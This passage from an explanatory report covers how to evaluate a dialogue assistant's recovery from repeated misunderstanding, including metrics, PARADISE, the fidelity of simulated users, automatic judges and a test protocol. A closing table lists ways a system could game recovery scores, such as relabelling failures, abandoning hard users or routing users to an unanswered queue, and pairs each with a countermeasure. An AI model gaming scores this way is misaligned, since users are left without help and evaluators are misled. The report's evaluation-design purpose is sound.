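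WilmerHale still listed the rule as proposed on 17 November, two days before the public hearing, and advised companies to comment before the city settled the final text. Levine had told reporters that the starting date would depend on how many comments came in, and that companies would then get a transition period to change their systems.

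## How can recovery be evaluated?

Like the share of conversations kept from staff, overall task success and average satisfaction can hide how well a system recovers.

Suppose 1,000 people use a booking assistant, which serves 900 of them correctly and misunderstands the other 100. A version that recovers with 74 of those 100 has an overall success rate of 97.4 percent, and a version that recovers with 96 has a rate of 99.6 percent. The first version fails 26 people and the second fails four, but their overall rates differ by only about two percentage points.

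Average satisfaction ratings are even less informative. If people who got what they wanted rate the service 4.5 out of 5 and everyone else rates it 1.5, the two averages are 4.42 and 4.49. If the survey appears only after a completed booking, people who gave up never see it, and both averages are 4.5.

To measure recovery, an evaluator has to identify the users the system misunderstood and track what happens to each of them, including after the chat closes.

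### Two systems compared

In a hypothetical example, two systems have each misunderstood 100 users once. System A's first attempt at repair works for 60 users, its second for 12 of the remaining 40, and its third for 2 of the remaining 28. The other 26 leave without help. System B does equally well on its first two attempts but then passes the remaining 28 users to staff, who help 24 of them.

The table assumes that every attempt, including a handover, takes one extra exchange.

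| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations kept from staff | 100 | 72 | A |
| Requests met without staff | 74 | 72 | A |
| Average extra exchanges, users served | 1.2 | 1.6 | A |
| Total extra exchanges, all 100 users | 168 | 168 | Equal |
| Requests met by the system or staff | 74 | 96 | B |
| Users left with nothing | 26 | 4 | B |

A company that pays its supplier for containment would choose A. Anyone who might be among the last 28 users would choose B.

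A seems quicker because its average leaves out the 26 people who had three failed attempts, while B's includes the 24 difficult cases that staff solved. Over all 100 users, the two systems take the same number of exchanges.

B helps 22 more people than A but uses 28 staff conversations. A company could also let A make its third attempt and then hand over the 26 users it still hasn't helped. If staff helped them at the same rate, about 96 of the 100 users would get what they wanted, the same as with B. This would take two fewer staff conversations, but those 26 people would each go through one more failed exchange. A does badly mainly because it doesn't hand people over to staff when the third attempt fails.

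### Measures that show recovery

The recovery rate after a given failure is the number of users helped by the next attempt, divided by the number who reached that failure. For A, the rates after the first, second and third failures are 60, 30 and 7 percent. The overall rate of 74 percent doesn't show that A's repairs have almost stopped working by the third attempt.

Estimating recovery rates for later failures takes a lot of data. With 2 successes among 28 users, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 24 percent. To measure a rate of about 10 percent to within five percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 140 users who have reached a third failure. If the system misunderstands one user in ten and 28 percent of those users reach a third failure, the evaluator would need to record about 5,000 conversations.

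Morosini and colleagues also measured extra turns to recovery, the number of turns between the first failure and recovery. The average should be reported with the share of users who recovered. In one of their tests, with the small model Qwen3-8B, starting again recovered only 69 of 87 failed games within the limit, while their own method recovered all 87.

The share of repeated replies is the proportion of replies after a failure that retry the same action with the same details. MIRAGE-Bench counted repeated clicks in much the same way. In the train booking, the second outward ticket counts as a repeat.

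The share of wrong answers given confidently is the proportion that include no stated assumption or doubt. For example, "I've moved your train" counts as confident, but "I'm assuming you mean the outward train" doesn't, even if the assumption is wrong. The test in "Pardon?" similarly gave a model credit for admitting that it had missed a word.

The evaluator has to record what happened to users whom the system never understood. Staff may have met the request, or the user may have found another way or left with nothing. Some users will have left with a wrong booking that they haven't noticed. The evaluator can't identify these users from the transcript alone, and has to compare the booking with what the user wanted.

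### From implicit recovery to PARADISE

In the 1990s, evaluators of telephone systems were already trying to measure recovery separately from overall success. In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino proposed a measure called implicit recovery, the share of partly misunderstood utterances to which the system still replies appropriately.

In their example, a caller asks for a morning train from Roma to Milano. The system picks up the destination and the time but loses the departure city, so it asks only where the caller wants to leave from. The caller answers "From Roma", and the system also wrongly detects a question about the ticket price. It ignores the question because a price doesn't fit that point in the conversation. An expert reading the logs would count both of the system's replies as implicit recoveries.

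A system gets credit under this measure for keeping what it understood and asking about the rest, as people do. But the measure leaves out utterances the system failed to interpret at all, and it covers one reply at a time, so it can't show whether the system is stuck in a loop. Danieli and Gerbino therefore also measured how many turns were used for corrections and how many callers got their information.

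A 1993 study compared two versions of an Italian train-timetable line. The cautious version made callers confirm details with a yes or no, as in "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" The quicker version included its interpretation in the next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The table gives the results for 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service.

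| Measure | Cautious version | Quicker version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that gave the caller the information | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| Implicit recovery | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 |
| Average length | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s |

When 15 members of the laboratory's staff made the calls, success rose to 96.6 and 83.3 percent, but implicit recovery hardly changed. Danieli and Gerbino concluded that implicit recovery measures the system's ability and doesn't depend on how cooperative the callers are. They define it as a share of the faulty utterances but describe the results as a share of turns, so the difference between the versions is more reliable than the figures themselves.

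The quicker version also told callers to contact a human operator after three failed requests to repeat. The success rate counts only information the system supplied, so a system that hands callers over to an operator is at the same disadvantage as System B is in the count of requests met without staff.

These results can't settle whether the higher success rate was worth almost twice as many turns. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using satisfaction ratings to decide. Their formula is

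Performance = *α* × N(*κ*) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ)

Here *κ* measures how many details, such as the city and the time, are correct by the end of the conversation. It corrects for lucky matches:

*κ* = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Each *c* is a quantity the system should minimize, such as the number of turns or repair utterances. N converts the figures into standard deviations from their averages so that they share a scale. Linear regression then finds the weights, *α* and *w*, that best predict how satisfied users said they were.

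Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users, eight for each of two systems modelled on the Italian ones. The cautious system was more accurate than the quick one, with an average *κ* of 0.83 against 0.66, but its conversations averaged 27 repair utterances against 10. In the regression, accuracy had a weight of 0.40 and repairs had a weight of 0.78. The quick system therefore scored higher overall, at 0.44 against −0.44.

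The invented data also show how an average can mislead. The quick system has the higher average rating because four of its eight users rated it 5 or 6, while nobody rated the cautious system above 4. But the quick system's other four users ended up with wrong details, compared with two of the cautious system's eight.

PARADISE can also score part of a conversation, such as the turns that repair the departure city, which lets an evaluator compare two repair moves separately from everything else the systems do. This assumes that weights fitted to whole conversations also apply to parts of them, an assumption that Walker and colleagues say needs testing.

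The method has a drawback for studying recovery because it lowers a system's score for making repairs. A system can make fewer repairs either by making fewer mistakes or by leaving its mistakes uncorrected. Uncorrected mistakes do reduce accuracy (*κ*), but with the invented weights, a drop of one standard deviation in repairs offsets a drop of almost two standard deviations in accuracy.

*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that evaluators now use PARADISE much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. The method needs a list of details with right and wrong values, which exists for a train booking but not for a request for help with a wedding speech.

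### How researchers build the tests

Tests of recovery need failures, and researchers have five main ways to get them.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injected misunderstanding | The tester changes a detail in the system's interpretation or scripts a wrong reply | The system might never make that mistake itself |
| Simulated user | A language model plays a user with a fixed goal and corrects the system | Real people may correct it differently, or leave |
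| Frozen history | Every system continues the same failed conversation | The system might never have got into that position |
| Replayed log | The tester sends a real user's old messages to a new system | The messages don't respond to the new replies |
| Live trial | Real users get one of several versions at random | Long runs of failures are rare, so it needs many users |

When testers inject an error, they know exactly which detail is wrong, so this approach suits methods that try to locate the mistake. When testers replay logs, a better system can get a worse result. Suppose a new assistant reads the train request correctly and moves the return journey. The next message in the log is still "No, I meant the return ticket", even though the booking is now correct. If the assistant then changes the booking, the test records a failure that the replayed message caused.

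Frozen histories help to compare systems after several failures. In live conversations, a good system fixes the easy cases early, so only the hardest ones are left by its third attempt. Its recovery rate after the third failure may therefore be lower than that of a poor system, which still has easy cases left. Starting both systems from the same conversations removes this difference, but a system may find it easier to escape another system's mistakes than its own, so it makes sense to include some histories from each system under test.

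### Do simulated users behave like real ones after a failure?

Many tests use language models to play the users because recruiting people is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test set. The people and the simulated users played the same customers and talked to the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2.

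The simulated users were clearer and more polite than people. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's when it simulated a user. People were polite in 15 percent of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49 percent. Simulated users also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, whereas a real customer might start by asking for help with a return "under Sarah". The assistant completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

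Zhou and colleagues counted phrases across whole conversations and found that people used more accusing language, such as "This is ridiculous", than simulated users did. Simulated users more often offered another way forward. GPT-4o, for example, did so in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people. Because the counts weren't limited to messages that followed the assistant's errors, they describe how each group talks in general and can't show how either reacts to a particular failure.

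*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to that question. Huang used real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compared the user's actual next message with one from a simulated user. When the assistant had rightly challenged the user, the GPT-based simulator disputed the reply 21 percent of the time and real users 19 percent. When the assistant had wrongly challenged the user, the simulator disputed the reply 49 percent of the time and real users 24 percent. When the assistant had wrongly endorsed what the user said, the simulator objected 58 percent of the time and real users 12 percent.

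A simulated user can therefore object more politely and much more reliably than a person. Both differences make recovery look easier, because the simulated user points out more of the assistant's mistakes, and in clearer words. Huang's data on real users covers only those who replied, so the gap would be wider if it included people who left without replying. The other three simulators Huang tried responded to being challenged or endorsed much as real users did, so an evaluator has to check each simulator separately.

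Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate how well an assistant does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries carry out 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. On tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants. On tasks with a 60 percent simulated success rate, it succeeded with 39 percent. Chance may explain part of these gaps, because each simulated rate came from only five runs.

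Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 percent of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, through ambiguous wording, misunderstandings or doing only part of the task. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would spend too little time on these problems, which are the ones recovery has to deal with.

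The assistant's success rate also depended on the user. It succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group. Replacing only the model that played the user changed the assistant's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent on the full set of shopping tasks.

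Checking a simulated user's replies one at a time can miss ways that simulated users differ from real ones. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, reviewed 312 replies from its simulated user and found only four incorrect. Each reply can be reasonable even if simulated users as a group are far more patient than real customers.

### Can training make simulated users more realistic?

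Telling a model to behave more like a real customer may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to GPT-5-mini's instructions, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users scored lower than most general-purpose models.

Training a simulator works better when the data come from users of the same system. For DIAL (December 2025), Zhu and colleagues trained a simulator on up to 160,000 conversations with their company's mental-health chatbot. They then trained a second model to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones and used its output to correct the simulator, repeating the process three times. Before these corrections, team members who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 67 percent of the time.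 Afterwards they picked it 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the simulator could predict real failures by comparing how often 14 versions of the chatbot had problems with simulated and with real users. The correlation was 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user without special training, and 0.82 for the best of the trained simulators. With only 14 chatbot versions, the true correlation for the trained simulator could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.94. GPT-5 identified the problems in both sets of conversations, so any kind of failure it tends to miss would be undercounted in both.

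This is good evidence that a company with many logged conversations can build a simulator that helps it choose between versions. The comparison covered all kinds of problems together, so it isn't yet evidence about repeated misunderstanding. A rail company would also need its own data, since people seeking emotional support behave differently from people changing a ticket.

Training on logs can introduce errors too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user built from logs of someone annoyed by an earlier assistant. The simulator can reproduce that annoyance as if it were part of the person's character and keep demanding corrections even when the new assistant makes no mistakes. The evaluation would then count successful recoveries as failures. With a simulator that approves faulty work, it would count failed recoveries as successes. An evaluator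 can test for both errors by giving the simulator conversations with correct and incorrect results and counting how often it objects to each.

### Can a program judge the results?

Someone also has to decide whether each conversation contained a loop and whether the repair worked. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial platforms that do this for voice systems. Ten people listened to each of 60 simulated calls to a financial company's customer-service agent. They judged, among other things, whether the agent avoided repeating itself and whether the call reached the expected outcome. The platforms judged transcripts of the same calls.

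In the study, the platform Evalion had an average F-score of 0.92, ahead of Cekura at 0.84 and Coval at 0.73. Three of the five authors work for Evalion. More importantly, the F-scores measure how well each platform identified good calls, whereas someone studying recovery needs to find the bad ones. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures are enough to work out how many bad calls each platform found.

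| | Evalion | Cekura | Coval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive calls caught, out of 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other calls wrongly called repetitive, out of 53 | 5 | 13 | 25 |
| Calls with a failed outcome caught, out of 13 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Successful calls wrongly called failures, out of 47 | 9 | 11 | 22 |

Every platform caught all seven repetitive calls. Low recall here means false alarms, not missed defects as the paper describes it. Only 22 percent of Coval's reports of repetition were correct, compared with 58 percent of Evalion's.

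How the platforms rank at judging call outcomes depends on what the evaluator needs. Coval came last in the study but caught twice as many failed calls as Evalion. The three platforms judged outcomes correctly 73, 73 and 62 percent of the time, while labeling every call a success would have been correct 78 percent of the time. All these counts are small, so chance could affect the results. For example, a judge that catches only two-thirds of repetitive calls in the long run would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all seven.

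Zhou and colleagues found a different bias when GPT-5.1 rated conversations. Compared with the people who had talked to the assistant, GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but judged task completion slightly more strictly.

Checking the final database avoids a judge's leniency, but the results often differ from users' assessments. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some τ-bench tasks have known faults, and the check can't distinguish a polite, correct refusal from a completed request.

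Users can also be wrong, since some leave satisfied with an incorrect booking. When a user is satisfied but the database record is wrong, an evaluator should examine the case separately and not treat either the user's judgment or the record as decisive.

Code can find repeated actions in the logs, and a database check can show which train the system booked. People still need to judge whether an explanation was clear and honest, and at least two should read each conversation because annotators in the breakdown challenges often disagreed. None of these comparisons tested whether automatic judges can tell that an assistant changed the right detail after a correction.

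### A protocol for repeated misunderstanding

Most existing tests stop after one correction or mix first failures with later ones. A test of repeated misunderstanding should include conversations with at least three failures on the same request, as well as cases in which the system should not keep trying.

| Case | In the train booking | A good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The user means the journey home and explains it three times | The right train, with the wrong bookings undone |
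| Impossible | The assistant has no tool for changing return journeys | It admits this and offers a route that works |
| Wrong correction | The user insists three times that a £42 fare is £36 | It checks the fare, keeps £42 and explains why |
| No failure | The user changes their mind from the 13th to the 14th | It makes the change without an apology or a transfer |

Each recoverable or impossible case should have three versions, with histories containing one, two and three failures. The system then continues the conversation with a simulated user until it succeeds, stops or reaches a limit. The test should also include some conversations that the system handles from the first message, to measure how often failures arise.

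Earlier work supplies parts of this design. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who ask for services that the assistant can't provide, and others who become more likely to express anger after each failure. To test how an assistant handles wrong corrections, an evaluator could adapt the misleading question that Lachenmaier and colleagues used, but should repeat the claim, because an assistant that rejects a wrong fare once may accept it the third time.

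Simulated users should also sometimes give up. If 30 percent of people leave after each failed attempt in the earlier example, System A serves about 69 of the 100 users instead of 74, and System B serves about 80 instead of 96. Testing only with simulated users who never leave would exaggerate the benefit of B's late handover and keep evaluators from seeing why an earlier one might be better. Evaluators can estimate the leaving rate from real logs.

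The protocol should score noticing, repairing and stopping separately. Suppose one system notices 90 percent of its failures and repairs half of those, while another notices half and repairs 90 percent of those. Both recover from 45 percent of their failures, but the first needs better repairs and the second needs better detection. The error analysis in *AppWorld-UL* includes agents that noticed a problem but still failed. Some invented the missing information, some asked a question too vague to help, and some received a clear answer but then forgot the earlier requirements.

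For noticing, the score can be

share of real failures noticed − share of problem-free conversations wrongly flagged

A system counts as detecting a failure if it questions or changes its wrong interpretation before acting on it again. A system that always or never asks "Did I get that wrong?" scores zero.

The repair score is the share of noticed failures after which the final booking matches what the user wanted. The system has to fix any damage from earlier attempts without changing the correct details. The evaluator should report this score after one, two and three failures, along with the number of extra turns.

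For stopping, the score can be

share of impossible cases ended properly − share of recoverable cases ended too early

"Properly" means that the system truthfully acknowledges its limit and gives the user an alternative that works. A handover in a recoverable case isn't always a mistake, so the evaluator should use the earlier stopping rule to set a maximum number of attempts in advance, and count a handover as too early only if it happens before that maximum is reached.

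### How a system could game the scores

A developer who knows how recovery is measured can improve most of the scores without helping users, and a model trained to maximise a score may learn to do the same.

| Score | How to game it | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Record a rephrased request as a new one, so the earlier failure disappears | Follow the user's goal, not the system's own records |
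| Extra turns | Abandon difficult users early, or pack every possible answer into one long reply | Report users left without help, and count reading time |
| Repeated replies | Make a trivial change, such as searching for 13 June instead of "the 13th" | Compare what the actions do |
| Confident wrong answers | Add "I may be wrong" to everything | Count doubts attached to correct answers |
| Noticing | Apologise after any message containing "no" | Include users who change their minds |
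| Repairing | Accept every correction | Include wrong corrections |
| Stopping | Transfer users to a queue that nobody answers | Count only alternatives that worked |

A system could also raise its repair rate by detecting only the failures that are easy to repair, since the rate covers only detected failures. Multiplying the repair rate by the share of failures detected gives the recovery rate over all failures, which a system can't raise by missing the hard ones.

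It is harder to prevent a system from adapting to the habits of one simulated user. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers questions fully may learn to ask five questions at once, which a real customer would ignore. Using several simulators and keeping one out of training reduces the risk, although simulators built on similar models may share habits.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the systems rank in the same order. For repeated misunderstanding, those tasks should start from conversations that have already failed two or three times. Otherwise most participants would succeed on the first or second attempt, and the test would again provide little evidence about those who did not.
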